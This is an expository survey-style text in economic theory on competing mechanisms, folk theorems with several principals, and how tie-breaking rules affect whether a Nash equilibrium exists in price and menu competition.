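Another approach still relies on truthful reports but has customers report more than their type. *Robust Equilibria in General Competing Mechanism Games* (2021) explains that a customer also knows what other firms are offering, and a firm may want its terms to depend on that. But if firm 1's terms depend on firm 2's, and firm 2's on firm 1's, a full description of either never ends. Epstein and Peters, in *A Revelation Principle for Competing Mechanisms*, construct a "universal" set of mechanisms that avoids this regress and contains every narrower model as a special case. The revelation principle holds again in this set. An equilibrium of a simpler model is robust if it remains an equilibrium when firms may use any mechanism in the universal set.

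In a survey of the field, Peters, in *Competing Mechanisms*, shows how a customer could describe a rival's mechanism without the description running on for ever. Suppose firm 1 can use mechanism P or Q and firm 2 can use X, Y or Z, and the customer's payoffs are as follows (the numbers are illustrative):

| | Firm 2 uses X | Firm 2 uses Y | Firm 2 uses Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 uses P | 10 | 6 | 4 |
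| Firm 1 uses Q | 7 | 10 | 5 |

Firm 1 wants to find out whether firm 2 is using mechanism X, Y or Z. It asks the customer what payoff she would get if firm 1 chose the mechanism that was best for her. An answer of 5 means that firm 2 is using Z, while 10 could mean X or Y. Firm 1 then asks what she would get if it used mechanism Q, and her answer, 7 or 10, distinguishes X from Y. Her answers refer only to payoffs, so they do not depend on the messages that either firm's mechanism uses or on what firm 1 is actually doing.

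In realistic markets, such reports would be far too complicated for customers to make. Martimort and Stole propose menus as a more practical alternative, but their result covers only a single customer. When a firm's decision depends on what several customers report together, no one customer can pick that decision from a list. Attar, Mariotti and Salanié rule this out with the condition described in the first section, that each contract depends only on dealings between one firm and one customer.

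Simple reports about the market are common, however. Peters describes shopping for a computer on Amazon, which offered to add a two-year warranty for \$77.99. He left the box unticked and went on to the cart, where a similar plan appeared at \$56.99. He had clicked through because he had seen this kind of pricing before, so his click conveyed information about the market rather than about how much he valued a warranty.

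### When almost anything is an equilibrium

If customers can tell one firm what another is doing, the first firm can punish the second. Peters illustrates the consequences with two principals and three agents. If both principals cooperate, all five players get 2. If only one cooperates, it gets $-1$, the other gets 3 and the agents get 0. If neither does, everyone gets 0. Left to themselves, the principals would not cooperate, because each gets more by not cooperating, whatever the other does.

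Suppose that each principal instead commits to do whatever a majority of the agents tell it. The agents tell both to cooperate as long as both have made this commitment. If one principal commits to anything else, the agents tell the other to stop cooperating, and the deviator gets at most zero. The two principals in Boultzis's counterexample lacked this kind of conditional punishment. But the same commitments also allow an equilibrium in which the agents tell neither principal to cooperate and everyone gets zero.

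The punishment works because no agent can change the outcome of a unanimous vote on her own. If one principal deviates by committing to cooperate whatever the agents say, the agents would all be better off letting the other principal keep cooperating. They still vote to punish because each expects the others to.

Yamashita (2010), in *Mechanism Games With Multiple Principals and Three or More Agents*, generalises the idea. Each agent reports her type and recommends a direct mechanism to each principal, which adopts a mechanism if all the agents, or all but one, recommend it. Yamashita proves that each principal has a threshold payoff, and that an allocation can arise in a pure equilibrium if and only if it is incentive compatible and gives every principal at least its threshold. The threshold is roughly what a principal can secure when its rivals choose mechanisms to keep its payoff low and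 the agents then behave in the way that is worst for it. Game theorists call such a result a folk theorem, after similar results for repeated games. Balázs Szentes has questioned the threshold with a game in which a principal ends up below it, but Peters notes that the problem disappears if principals can randomise.

The extra equilibria can make an otherwise efficient market inefficient. In Peters's main example, two sellers each have one unit, which is worth nothing to them, and two buyers each have a private value for a unit, either low or high. A double auction, in which both sides submit bids, always sells both units. In the inefficient equilibrium, each seller posts a high price on its own website before the auction and promises a refund to any buyer who finds the good at that price or less. One unit then goes unsold whenever at least one buyer has the low value, which happens more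 than half the time. If either seller posts a different offer, everyone goes to the auction and bids zero, so that seller earns nothing. The sellers earn more in this equilibrium than from the auction alone if the buyers' values are sufficiently likely to be the same.

Peters concludes that competition in mechanisms has no counterpart to the first welfare theorem, since an equilibrium need not be efficient. But something like the second welfare theorem seems to hold, because firms and customers can often sustain an efficient outcome if they coordinate on it.

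### How far the folk theorems reach

Yamashita's result requires every agent to communicate with every principal, including those she does not trade with. *Competing Mechanisms and Folk Theorems* (Attar, Campioni and colleagues, 2021) studies markets in which a customer can communicate only with the firm she deals with. In one of its examples, many feasible allocations give every principal more than the worst its rivals could impose on it, but none of them is an equilibrium because the agents who would have to order a punishment cannot communicate with the principal that would carry it out. In another example, a principal gets less than the bound that a folk theorem would guarantee. A market with exclusive contracts therefore may not have the full range of equilibria that Yamashita found.

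A firm may also be able to undermine a punishment by telling different customers different things. *Keeping the Agents in the Dark* (Attar, Campioni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two firms and three customers. Firm 2 earns 5 if firm 1's decision matches the state of the market and 6 if it does not. Only two of the customers know the state. All three get 8 if both firms match the state, 1 if only firm 1 does, and 4.5 if firm 1 does not. When everything the firms disclose is public, the customers can discipline one another by voting and keep firm 2's payoff at 5.

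Suppose firm 2 makes its decision at random, with one option more likely than the other, and reveals it privately to one of the informed customers. When she learns that firm 2 has failed to match the state, she wants firm 1 to fail too, so firm 1 cannot rely on her. The uninformed customer does not know the state. The other informed customer has to guess firm 2's decision, and she expects the more likely one, which matches only one of the states. She therefore wants firm 1 to match that state and miss the other, which means taking the same decision in both. Firm 2 can secure at least $5+\tfrac16$ this way, whatever mechanism firm 1 uses.

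Private disclosures remove some equilibria in this way, but they also create new ones. Manufacturers, for example, might collude more effectively by giving their common retailers different information about how supply will respond to demand. Attar and colleagues recover a revelation principle for this setting, in which each agent truthfully tells each principal her type and the private signals she has received from the others. The principle makes the set of equilibria easier to describe but does not select one.

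Where a folk theorem applies, an allocation can be an equilibrium if it is incentive compatible and gives each firm its threshold. Both efficient and wasteful allocations can meet these conditions, so the difficulty is to select the efficient one.

Equilibrium selection is a problem even for a single principal with several agents. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, proves that the revelation principle can hold in every environment only if the principal assumes that the agents will play her favourite equilibrium, and therefore calls it a "principle of optimism". Competing principals cannot all rely on this assumption, because one firm's favourite equilibrium may be its rival's least favourite. Even when the firms prefer the same equilibrium, it may be inefficient. In Peters's auction, both sellers prefer the equilibrium in which goods go unsold.

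## How ties between offers can destroy equilibrium, and how efficient tie-breaking restores it

A market may have too many equilibria when customers can tell one firm about another's offers, but it may have none when firms simply post their terms. The rule for which offer a customer takes when she likes two equally well can be enough to rule out an equilibrium.

### One buyer and two prices

Two firms sell the same product to one buyer, who values it at 3 and buys from whichever firm is cheaper. Firm 1's cost of supplying the product is 0, and firm 2's is 1. Each firm can charge any price from 0 to 3. Everybody knows this, so there is no adverse selection yet.

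If the buyer chooses firm 1 when the offers tie, both firms charging 1 is an equilibrium. Firm 1 makes the sale and earns 1. It would earn less by lowering its price and would lose the buyer by raising it. Firm 2 earns nothing, but it could win the buyer only by selling below cost.

Now suppose a tied buyer tosses a coin. At a price of 0.9, firm 1 would win the buyer for certain and earn 0.9. At 0.99 it would earn 0.99, and for any price below 1, a slightly higher price that is still below 1 earns more. But at a price of 1 the firms tie, and firm 1 expects to earn only 0.5. Firm 1 therefore has no best reply.

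No other pair of prices is an equilibrium either. If the firms tie at any price above zero, firm 1 wants to undercut, and if they tie at zero, firm 2 loses money. If firm 1 charges strictly less, it can raise its price a little and still make the sale. If firm 2 charges strictly less, either it sells at a loss or firm 1 would do better to undercut it.

This failure concerns pure strategies only, as Blume (2003), in *Bertrand without fudge*, pointed out. Suppose firm 1 charges 1 and firm 2 picks a price at random, evenly between 1 and 2. If firm 1 raised its price to some $p$ in that range, it would make the sale with probability $2-p$ and expect to earn

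$$p(2-p)=1-(p-1)^2 ,$$

which is highest at $p=1$. Firm 2 earns nothing at any price in its range and would lose money below it. So neither firm wants to change, and firm 1 sells at a price of 1, just as it did when the tie rule favoured it. The coin no longer matters because the probability of a tie is zero.

Similar strategies can support any price between 0 and 1, with firm 2 randomising just above a price that would not cover its costs. Kartik (2010), in *A Note on Undominated Bertrand Equilibria*, rules these equilibria out by excluding weakly dominated strategies. A strategy is weakly dominated if another strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. In every equilibrium that remains, firm 1 serves the whole market at firm 2's cost. By this test, the equilibrium in which firm 2 randomises just above 1 is more convincing than the one in which both firms charge 1, because a firm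 can never profit by charging exactly its cost but might by charging slightly more.

Blume's "fudge" refers to the ways textbooks had avoided the problem, such as a tie rule that favours the low-cost firm, or prices in whole cents. With whole cents and a coin toss to break ties, firm 1, the low-cost firm, can win the buyer by charging 0.99 while firm 2 charges 1.00, and neither gains by changing its price. A tie rule in firm 1's favour produces nearly the same outcome without the undercutting.

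### Why the standard proofs fail

John Nash's 1950 existence theorem and Irving Glicksberg's 1952 extension both require payoffs to be continuous, meaning that a small change in anyone's strategy changes everyone's payoff only slightly. Continuity ensures that every player has a best reply to whatever the others do, and that best replies do not suddenly disappear as the others adjust. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees an equilibrium, in which every player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies.

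Firm 1's profit is discontinuous. When firm 2's price is 1, firm 1's profit rises towards 1 as it raises its own price towards 1, drops to 0.5 when the prices tie, and is zero at any higher price. Reny (2020), in *Nash Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games*, notes that such jumps are common in economics. For example, a bidder's payoff jumps when her bid becomes large enough to win, and a politician's jumps when a small change of position secures a majority.

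Competition in menus can make the jumps larger because the gains that two menus offer, $v_1(t)$ and $v_2(t)$, may be equal over a whole range of types. Two firms that post identical menus, for example, tie for every customer, and either could take the entire market by cutting all its prices slightly. If the gains are equal only where they cross at a single type, only that type is indifferent, and it makes up a zero share of a continuous population.

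### Two conditions that can replace continuity

In *On the Existence of Pure and Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibria*, Reny (1999) proved an existence theorem that allows payoffs to jump as long as the jumps leave players with secure ways to improve. Economists usually check two simpler conditions that together imply Reny's condition.

A game is payoff secure if each firm can protect its profit, to within any small amount, against small changes by its rivals. In symbols, for every pair of menus $(C_i,C_{-i})$ and every $\varepsilon>0$, firm $i$ has a menu $C_i^*$ such that

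$$\Pi_i(C_i^*,C_{-i}')\;\ge\;\Pi_i(C_i,C_{-i})-\varepsilon \qquad\text{for every } C_{-i}' \text{ close enough to } C_{-i}.$$

The price example satisfies the condition. A profitable firm can cut its price slightly and keep the buyer even if its rival also changes its price a little, while a firm making no profit can charge its own cost.

The other condition, reciprocal upper semicontinuity, concerns what happens when a sequence of menus $C^n=(C_1^n,C_2^n)$ approaches a limit $C$ and the firms' profits converge along the way. If one firm's profit drops at the limit, another's must rise there:

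$$\lim_n \Pi_i(C^n)>\Pi_i(C)\ \text{ for some } i \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lim_n \Pi_j(C^n)<\Pi_j(C)\ \text{ for some } j .$$

Reny traces the idea to Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin, who in 1986 required the players' total payoff to be upper semicontinuous. This means that the total may jump up at a limit but not down:

$$\limsup_n \sum_i \Pi_i(C^n)\;\le\;\sum_i \Pi_i(C).$$

Leo Simon noticed a year later that when a firm loses, it is enough for someone else to gain, even if the gain is smaller than the loss. The condition on the total is therefore stricter than Simon's, but it is often easier to check.

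The price example shows the difference. Let firm 1's price rise towards firm 2's, which stays fixed, and compare profits just before the tie with profits at the tie (firm 1's come first):

| Firm 2's price | Just before the tie | At the tie, coin toss | At the tie, buyer goes to firm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2, 0 | 1, 0.5 | 2, 0 |
| 1 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0 | 1, 0 |

At a price of 2, the coin toss makes firm 1 lose 1 in profit and firm 2 gain 0.5. Total profit falls, but the weaker condition holds because firm 2 gains. At a price of 1, firm 1 loses 0.5 and firm 2 gains nothing because it would be selling at cost, so the weaker condition fails too. If the buyer goes to firm 1 instead, there is no drop in profit.

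To see why the two conditions are enough, take a strategy profile that is not an equilibrium, and let $u^*$ be the limit of the payoffs along some sequence of profiles approaching it. If $u^*$ equals the payoffs at the profile itself, some player has a profitable deviation, and payoff security lets it secure almost all of the gain. If $u^*$ differs from those payoffs, reciprocity implies that some player gets more at the profile than in $u^*$, and payoff security lets that player secure almost the higher amount. In either case, some player can secure strictly more than $u^*$ gives it, even if the others move slightly. Reny calls this property better-reply security.

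The player who can improve may differ from one pair of prices to another. When two firms charge the same price above cost, each would like to undercut the other. But at a nearby pair of unequal prices, which firm's planned cut is profitable depends on which price is higher, as Reny (2013) notes in an earlier paper also called *Nash Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games*.

Reny's theorem states that a better-reply secure game has a pure equilibrium if the strategy sets are compact and convex and each payoff is quasiconcave in the player's own strategy. Compact means, roughly, that the sets are bounded and include their limits. Convex means that any average of two strategies is also a strategy, and quasiconcave means that such an average never does worse than the worse of the two. The proof supposes that there is no equilibrium. The secured improvements could then be combined into a rule that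 assigns better replies to every profile, and this rule would have a fixed point, where some player's strategy would have to be a better reply than itself, which is impossible.

At the price of 1 with a coin toss, better-reply security fails, as the argument suggests. Prices close to the tie can give profits arbitrarily near 1 and 0, and neither firm can secure more than that. But the firms do not get these profits at the tie itself, so the tie is not an equilibrium.

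Neither payoff security nor reciprocal upper semicontinuity is sufficient alone for a pure equilibrium to exist. Carmona (2003), in *On the Existence of Equilibria in Discontinuous Games*, constructs two quasiconcave games, one payoff secure and the other reciprocally upper semicontinuous. Neither game has a pure equilibrium, or even a profile from which every player could gain at most a very small amount by deviating.

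### Dividing tied customers between menus

To apply these ideas to menus, one has to say what a firm earns from a tied customer. Page and Monteiro begin with the set of contracts that type $t$ likes best when she looks at all the menus together. Firm $i$'s potential profit, $\pi_i(t,C_1,C_2)$, is the most it could earn from her if she chose from this set in its favour, or zero if it has nothing in the set. The definition includes ties. (In the preprint by Horst and Moreno-Bromberg, the formula for this profit has a strict inequality, which would make the profit from every tied customer zero and leave a tie-breaking rule nothing to divide.)

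Potential profit is upper semicontinuous. Suppose the menus gradually approach a limit. Because the customer's preferences are continuous, the contracts she likes best along the way approach a contract that is still among her best at the limit. The firm's potential profit at the limit is therefore at least as high as the level it was approaching. It may be higher if a contract she used to reject has become as good for her as the one she chose.

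However, potential profit counts a tied customer once for each firm, so it cannot be what the firms receive. Page and Monteiro nevertheless use it as the payoff in their game. Taken literally, this means that if two firms with no costs both charge 3 in the one-buyer market, each is credited with the full 3 and, oddly, has no reason to undercut the other. Horst and Moreno-Bromberg mention the opposite convention, in which each firm assumes that ties will go against it. This preserves payoff security but not reciprocity, because both firms may count a tied customer as lost even though one of them will serve that customer.

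A tie-breaking rule gives an actual division. Let $f_i(t)$ be the share of type-$t$ customers that firm $i$ serves, with $f_1(t)+f_2(t)=1$. If a customer strictly prefers one firm's offer, that firm serves her, and the rule has a choice only if she is indifferent. With $\mu$ for the distribution of types, firm $i$'s profit is

$$\Pi_i(C_1,C_2)=\int \pi_i(t,C_1,C_2)\,f_i(t)\,\mu(dt).$$

The efficient tie-breaking rule awards each tied customer to the firm that would profit more from her, and may divide her in any way if the two profits are equal. Assume that firms list no contract priced below cost, so that $\pi_i$ is never negative. For each type, $\pi_1f_1+\pi_2f_2$ is a weighted average of two numbers, and it is largest when all the weight is on the larger number. Under the efficient rule, therefore,

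$$\Pi_1+\Pi_2=\int \max\{\pi_1(t,C_1,C_2),\,\pi_2(t,C_1,C_2)\}\,\mu(dt).$$

No other tie-breaking rule gives a larger total profit for the same menus. The larger of two upper semicontinuous functions is upper semicontinuous, and averaging over types preserves this when profits are bounded. Total profit therefore never drops at a limit, which is Dasgupta and Maskin's condition.

The same care is needed when a customer is indifferent between buying and staying out. Horst and Moreno-Bromberg assume that she stays out. But then even a monopolist facing a buyer with value 3 has no best price, because she buys at any price below 3 but not at 3 itself. Page and Monteiro treat "no contract" as the offer of a fictitious firm that earns nothing. This avoids the problem, because the efficient rule then has an indifferent customer buy whenever the sale is profitable.

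### Protecting profit with a small price cut

The remaining step is to show payoff security. Given any menu $C_i$, it is enough for firm $i$ to cut every price by $\varepsilon$ and delete the contracts whose price would then fall below cost.

If the firm was earning more than $\varepsilon$ from a customer, her contract is still on the menu and is now worth $\varepsilon$ more to her. Every surviving contract gets the same cut, so hers is still at least as good for her as the firm's others. If the rival's menu changes so little that none of its contracts improves for her by as much as $\varepsilon$, she strictly prefers firm $i$, which keeps her and loses only $\varepsilon$. The firm was earning at most $\varepsilon$ from any other customer, so it cannot lose more than that even if she leaves.

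Suppose a firm earns 2 on each of half its customers and 0.05 on each of the rest. A cut of 0.1 costs it 0.1 on each customer in the first half and at most 0.05 on each of the others, so the average cost is at most 0.075.

The rival's change must be small for all types at once. This holds in Horst and Moreno-Bromberg's market because a small change in a product alters any client's valuation by at most a fixed multiple of the change, whatever her risk aversion. The construction also requires the firm's profit to be the sum of what it earns from each client, so it fails for a firm that is trying to reduce its total risk.

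This argument doesn't depend on the tie-breaking rule, because the cut turns ties into strict preferences. Monteiro and Page accordingly prove in *Catalog competition and Nash equilibrium in nonlinear pricing games* (2008) that competition in menus is payoff secure under any tie-breaking rule. The rule matters only for the condition on total profit.

### From pure to random menus

Reny's theorem does not apply directly to menus, because firms cannot average menus and profit need not be quasiconcave in them. Letting firms choose menus at random solves the first problem, as the opening section noted. It also solves the second, because expected profit is linear in a firm's own probabilities.

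But conditions that hold for pure strategies may fail when players randomise. Carmona illustrates this with a game devised by Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe. Two players each choose a number between 0 and 1. Player 2 wins 1 from player 1 if her number is larger than his by less than a half. If the numbers are equal, or hers is larger by exactly a half, neither wins anything. In all other cases player 1 wins 1 from player 2.

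The highest average payoff Player 1 can guarantee himself is $1/3$, which he does by choosing 0, $1/2$ and 1 with equal probability. The lowest average to which Player 2 can hold him is $3/7$, which she does by choosing $1/4$, $1/2$ and 1 with probabilities $1/7$, $2/7$ and $4/7$. These two values would have to be equal in an equilibrium, so the game has no equilibrium even in mixed strategies, although it is zero-sum and is payoff secure in pure strategies.

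The problem is payoff security. A player who knows the opponent's number can choose a safe reply to it, but he may not find a single reply that is safe against every number a randomising opponent might draw.

Monteiro and Page solve this problem in *Uniform payoff security and Nash equilibrium in compact games* (2007) by requiring the same protective strategy $C_i^*$ to work against every strategy of the rivals. The size of the change in the rivals' strategies that it can withstand may still depend on what those strategies are. Payoff security then carries over to mixed strategies. The price cut meets this stronger requirement because the firm can construct it knowing only its own menu and $\varepsilon$.

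Dasgupta and Maskin's condition also carries over when firms randomise. Expected total profit is then an average of the totals for particular pairs of menus, and if none of those totals can drop at a limit, the average cannot either. Simon's weaker condition does not extend to averages as easily, which is a good reason to work with total profit.

Horst and Moreno-Bromberg prove that if ties are broken efficiently, profit-maximising firms have an equilibrium in which each firm may choose its menu at random. They assume that each firm assembles its derivatives from a finite list of basic products, which it buys in markets that its clients cannot enter. This gives each contract a definite cost and keeps the set of possible menus compact.

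The theorem does not describe the menus that firms post in equilibrium or show whether there are several equilibria. Particular markets may have a pure equilibrium, but the theorem does not guarantee one.

### When other rules fail, and when they work

*Catalog competition and Nash equilibrium in nonlinear pricing games* also shows that the theorem can fail without its tie-breaking rule. It gives an example in which ties are broken at random with equal probability and no Nash equilibrium exists. Equilibrium can still exist under equal division in other cases, as it does with Blume's random prices.

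A change to the one-buyer market shows that, under equal division, there can be no equilibrium even when firms can randomise their prices. Suppose that firm 2, whose cost is still 1, can sell only at a list price of 2, and that it has a second customer who would never buy from firm 1. Firm 2 earns 1 from this customer, so it always keeps its offer open. Firm 1, competing for the original buyer, wants to charge just under 2. It can improve on any price below 2, or any random mix of such prices, by moving closer to 2, but if it charges 2 it loses half the sales. It therefore has no best reply, even a random one. If the tied buyer instead goes to firm 1, which would earn 2 from her where firm 2 would earn 1, there is an equilibrium in which both firms charge 2.

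In that market firm 2 cannot change its price, but the problem can also arise when everyone is free to choose. Olszewski and Siegel (2023), in *Equilibrium existence in games with ties*, describe an auction they credit to Lebrun. Two bidders each submit a bid of zero or more, the higher bidder wins and pays her bid, and a coin flip decides ties. The object is worth nothing to bidder 1. Bidder 2's value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and only she knows it.

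If bidder 1 bids zero, bidder 2 wants to make the smallest possible bid above zero, and there is no such bid. If bidder 1 sometimes bids more than zero, she must be certain to lose at those bids, since she would lose money by winning. But bidder 2 will not outbid her when bidder 2's own value is lower still. Bidder 1 therefore cannot randomise over bids above zero without risking a loss of money, unlike firm 2 in Blume's equilibrium, which could choose prices above its cost. If ties go to whoever values the object more, both can bid zero and bidder 2 wins.

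Hidden information can also make both sides lose from a tie at once. In one of Reny's examples, two bidders have private values spread evenly between 1 and 3, and a coin again decides ties. Suppose each bids 1 when her value is above 2 and very slightly less than 1 otherwise. A bidder with a high value then beats one with a low value, and each bidder's expected payoff is about 0.625. If the lower bids rise to exactly 1, every auction ends in a tie and each bidder's expected payoff falls to 0.5. If ties instead went to the bidder with the higher value, each bidder's expected payoff would be $2/3$, so it would not drop.

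That auction still has an equilibrium, in which each bidder bids halfway between 1 and her own value, so ties have probability zero. Reciprocal upper semicontinuity is therefore not necessary for existence, although it is sufficient in combination with the other conditions.

Olszewski and Siegel offer a less demanding test for games in which payoffs jump only at ties. Each player could separately break a tie in its own favour, for instance by undercutting slightly. Roughly, the test requires the payoffs from these separate moves to add up to more than the best total the players could reach together by changing their strategies slightly.

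The condition explains why a coin toss does no harm when two firms have equal costs. If both have costs of zero and charge 2, each could earn almost 2 by undercutting. Those profits add up to almost 4, but the firms can jointly earn only about 2. When both charge zero, neither earns anything and profits do not jump, so both can charge zero in equilibrium. If the costs are instead 0 and 1 and the firms tie at a price of 1, the profits they could earn separately add up to at most 1. That is also the most they can jointly earn at nearby prices, so the condition fails.

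When players have private information, economists have proved the existence of equilibrium only in special cases, and the general problem remains unsolved. Olszewski and Siegel give the example of first-price auctions in which bidders' information is correlated and each bidder's value depends on the others' information.

### What the rule makes efficient

The efficient tie-breaking rule is defined by the firms' profits, but for given menus it also maximises the surplus of firms and customers together. If firm $i$ serves a tied customer of type $t$, their joint surplus is

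$$v(t)+\pi_i(t,C_1,C_2),$$

where $v(t)$ is her gain from her best offer. That gain is the same with either firm, or she would not be tied. Choosing the firm with the larger profit therefore gives the larger surplus, and the customer loses nothing by it.

In the one-buyer market the rule is simple because firm 1 always has the lower cost. It is harder to state when each firm has the lower cost for some qualities. If the basic and premium makers from the earlier example offered the same quality at the same price, tied customers should go to the basic maker for qualities below 3.5 and to the premium maker above. A fixed percentage split cannot achieve this, because the right division depends on the menus. The rule also has to cover every pair of menus the firms might post, not only the equilibrium pair, because a firm considering a new menu has to know which tied customers it would get. This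 does not establish whether the market would follow such a rule without someone to enforce it.

An efficient division of tied customers does not make the menus efficient. Suppose two identical firms both post the monopolist's price list from the quality market with types between 0 and 1. Every customer is tied and both firms would earn the same from her, so any division is efficient. But surplus is $1/8$, below the maximum of $1/6$. These menus are not an equilibrium, since each firm would undercut the other.

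In the menus that the basic and premium makers post in equilibrium, only one type is indifferent between the two firms, and both would earn the same from her. Every tie-breaking rule is therefore efficient for these menus, but the market still loses surplus because the firms distort quality.

Random menus can add a further loss. If the less suitable firm draws the more generous menu, customers strictly prefer that firm, so there is no tie and the tie-breaking rule cannot send them to the more suitable one.

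## Who breaks the ties: markets, communication or a regulator

If the indifferent buyer chose the low-cost firm, the one-buyer market had an equilibrium in which both firms charged 1, but she has no reason of her own to choose that firm. A theorist can assume that choice, but in an actual market somebody has to make it. Whether that takes a regulator depends on what the person who breaks the tie knows and on whether competition between the firms can remove the tie.

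### The rule as part of the solution

Simon and Zame (1990), in *Discontinuous Games and Endogenous Sharing Rules*, argue that when the economic problem leaves open who serves an indifferent customer, the tie-breaking rule should be part of the solution rather than fixed in advance. A solution consists of a sharing rule (a tie-breaking rule that may also split customers) and strategies, possibly random, that are best replies to each other under that rule. They prove that a solution always exists.

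Their best-known example is a road four units long, with customers spread evenly along it who visit the nearer of two psychologists. One may practise anywhere in California, which covers the first three units, and the other anywhere in Oregon, which covers the last. The Oregon psychologist always does best at the border. The Californian then gets more customers the closer she is to the border, up to nearly 3 units. But if she moves to the border and they split the customers equally, she gets only 2. She has no best location, so there is no equilibrium. If the split at the border is instead 3 to 1 in her favour, both locate there and neither wants to move.

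Every split in this example divides the same total of 4, so equal division is as efficient as any other. It fails because the Oregon psychologist cannot protect his 2 units. The Californian can reduce them to about 1 by moving slightly away from the border. Firms that compete in menus can protect their profits with a small price cut, so an efficient rule is enough for them.

Monteiro and Page (2009), in *Endogenous mechanisms and Nash equilibrium in competitive contracting games*, apply the same idea to menus. They show that, under fairly mild conditions, there is a tie-breaking mechanism that gives the firms' game a Nash equilibrium, which they call an endogenous Nash mechanism. *Catalog competition and Nash equilibrium in nonlinear pricing games* had already identified the efficient rule as one such mechanism, whereas the later theorem establishes only that some rule works. The proof does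 not explain how firms and customers would come to follow such a rule, although Monteiro and Page describe the mechanism as one that emerges in the market.

In common agency, the agent is the obvious candidate for breaking ties. Carmona and Fajardo (2009), in *Existence of equilibrium in common agency games with adverse selection*, generalise Simon and Zame's theorem to prove that menu games with enough continuity have a subgame perfect equilibrium. Subgame perfection requires the agent to choose optimally from any menus the principals might post, including those they do not post in equilibrium. The tie-breaking rule then describes what she does when she is indifferent.

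The agent has an advantage over a regulator in breaking ties because she knows her type. She can follow a rule that sends different types to different firms without revealing her own. But equilibrium requires only that she lose nothing by following the rule. To follow the efficient rule, she would also have to know which firm gains more from her and care enough to act on it.

### Bidders who know something the auctioneer does not

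Simon and Zame's result does not extend to games in which the competitors themselves have private information. Jackson, Simon, Swinkels and Zame (2002) show in *Communication and Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games of Incomplete Information* that such games may have no tie-breaking rule under which an equilibrium exists.

An auction with two bidders illustrates the difficulty. The object is worth 1 to bidder 1. Its value to bidder 2, which only he knows, is uniformly distributed between 1 and 2. The higher bidder wins and pays his bid.

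Bidder 1 cannot make a profit in equilibrium. If both bidders expected to profit, neither would ever make a bid that was sure to lose. Their lowest bids would then tie with positive probability, and each would gain by bidding slightly more. Bidder 2 must therefore bid at least 1, or bidder 1 could sometimes win at a price below 1 and make a profit. So if bidder 2's value is $v$, he earns at most $v-1$.

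Now let $F(b)$ be the probability that bidder 1 bids less than some $b<1$. Bidder 2 could bid $b$ himself and earn at least $(v-b)F(b)$, so equilibrium requires

$$(v-b)\,F(b)\;\le\;v-1 \qquad\text{for every } v>1 .$$

As $v$ approaches 1, the right-hand side goes to zero while $v-b$ does not, so $F(b)$ must be zero. Bidder 1 therefore never bids below 1. She also never bids above 1, because she would sometimes win at a loss. So she bids exactly 1, and bidder 2 wants to win at that price. Unless he is certain to win the tie, he wants to bid slightly more than 1, and there is no smallest such bid.

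Blume's random prices do not help here. Bidder 1 would have to bid just below 1 often enough to stop bidder 2 from lowering his bid. But when bidder 2's value is barely above 1, he has so little to lose that any chance of winning at a lower price tempts him to bid less.

An auctioneer who knows which bidder is which can solve the problem by announcing that bidder 2 wins all ties. If the bidders may have swapped roles and only they know it, the tie at 1 must still go to whoever has the higher value. A rule that favours one bidder by name picks the wrong bidder in one of the two cases, and a coin toss fails in both, so no rule that uses only names and bids gives an equilibrium.

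Jackson and colleagues restore the existence of equilibrium by letting the players communicate. In this auction, each bidder can write a value next to the bid, and a tie goes to the higher announced value. Both then bid 1 and announce their values truthfully, so the bidder with the higher value wins. The bidder with value 1 could win by exaggerating, but would gain nothing by paying 1 for an object worth 1. The equilibrium therefore relies on this bidder telling the truth even though lying would do them no harm.

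In most models of competing menus, the firms know each other's costs, and the customer who breaks the tie has the private information. The auction is closer to a market where each firm privately knows its own cost. In such a market, a customer who wanted to break a tie in favour of the low-cost firm could not tell which firm that was.

### One choice that several principals must accept

An agent who knows everything may still be unable to break ties in a way that sustains a given set of menus. *Decomposing Common Agency* (Feng, 2026) gives an example with two principals and one agent, who must take an option from each principal. Principal 1 can offer $a$ and $a'$, principal 2 can offer $b$ and $b'$, and no money changes hands.

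With an agent of the first type, principal 1 gets 5 from $a$ and principal 2 gets 5 from $b$, while the other options give them nothing. This agent is indifferent between the pairs $(a,b')$ and $(a',b)$ and prefers both to $(a,b)$, so one principal must get nothing. An agent of the second type takes $(a',b')$, which gives each principal 10.

If ties always went its way, each principal would want to offer both options. Let $p$ be the probability of the first type and $q$ the probability that this type chooses $(a,b')$. A principal that offered only its favourite option for the first type would get $5p$. Both principals therefore keep both options only if

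$$5pq+10(1-p)\ge 5p \qquad\text{and}\qquad 5p(1-q)+10(1-p)\ge 5p .$$

Adding the two gives $20(1-p)\ge 5p$, or $p\le 4/5$. If the first type is more common than that, no value of $q$ works, and a regulator who dictated the agent's choice at ties could not sustain these menus either. The game still has an equilibrium, in which principal 1 offers only $a$ and principal 2 only $b$, but there the first type gets a pair she likes less than either pair she would have chosen.

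Feng shows that the conflict cannot arise if the agent is never indifferent between combinations of options, or if her ranking of one principal's options does not depend on what she takes from the others. It also disappears if all but one of the principals offer a single option. In the example, the principals cannot improve an offer slightly, but firms that set prices can.

### Winning a tie with a slightly better offer

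Take a market with private values and exclusive contracts in which no firm lists a contract below cost. Suppose the menus $C_1$ and $C_2$ are an equilibrium under some tie-breaking rule, which may be as arbitrary as one likes. Firm $i$ could make the price cut of $\varepsilon$ from the proof of payoff security. It would win every tied customer from whom it could earn more than $\varepsilon$ and give up at most $\varepsilon$ on each customer. The cut must not pay, however small $\varepsilon$ is, so

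$$\int \pi_i(t)\,f_i(t)\,\mu(dt)\;\ge\;\int \pi_i(t)\,\mu(dt),
\qquad\text{and hence}\qquad
\int \pi_i(t)\,\big(1-f_i(t)\big)\,\mu(dt)=0 .$$

Here $\pi_i(t)$ is again the most that firm $i$ could earn from type $t$ given the menus, and $f_i(t)$ is the share of that type it serves. The result means that, apart from a negligible set of types, each firm already serves everyone from whom its menu could earn a profit. Since two firms cannot both serve the same customer, at most one firm can profit from a tied group of customers, and that firm serves them all, as the efficient rule prescribes. If firms choose their menus at random, the same calculation holds on average over the menus they draw.

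Every such equilibrium also survives if a regulator imposes the efficient rule. Under that rule, firm $i$ can earn at most the average of $\pi_i$ from a new menu, and it could already get within $\varepsilon$ of this amount under the old rule by cutting the menu's prices slightly. The efficient rule can also add equilibria, which makes it useful where the old rule leaves the market without one.

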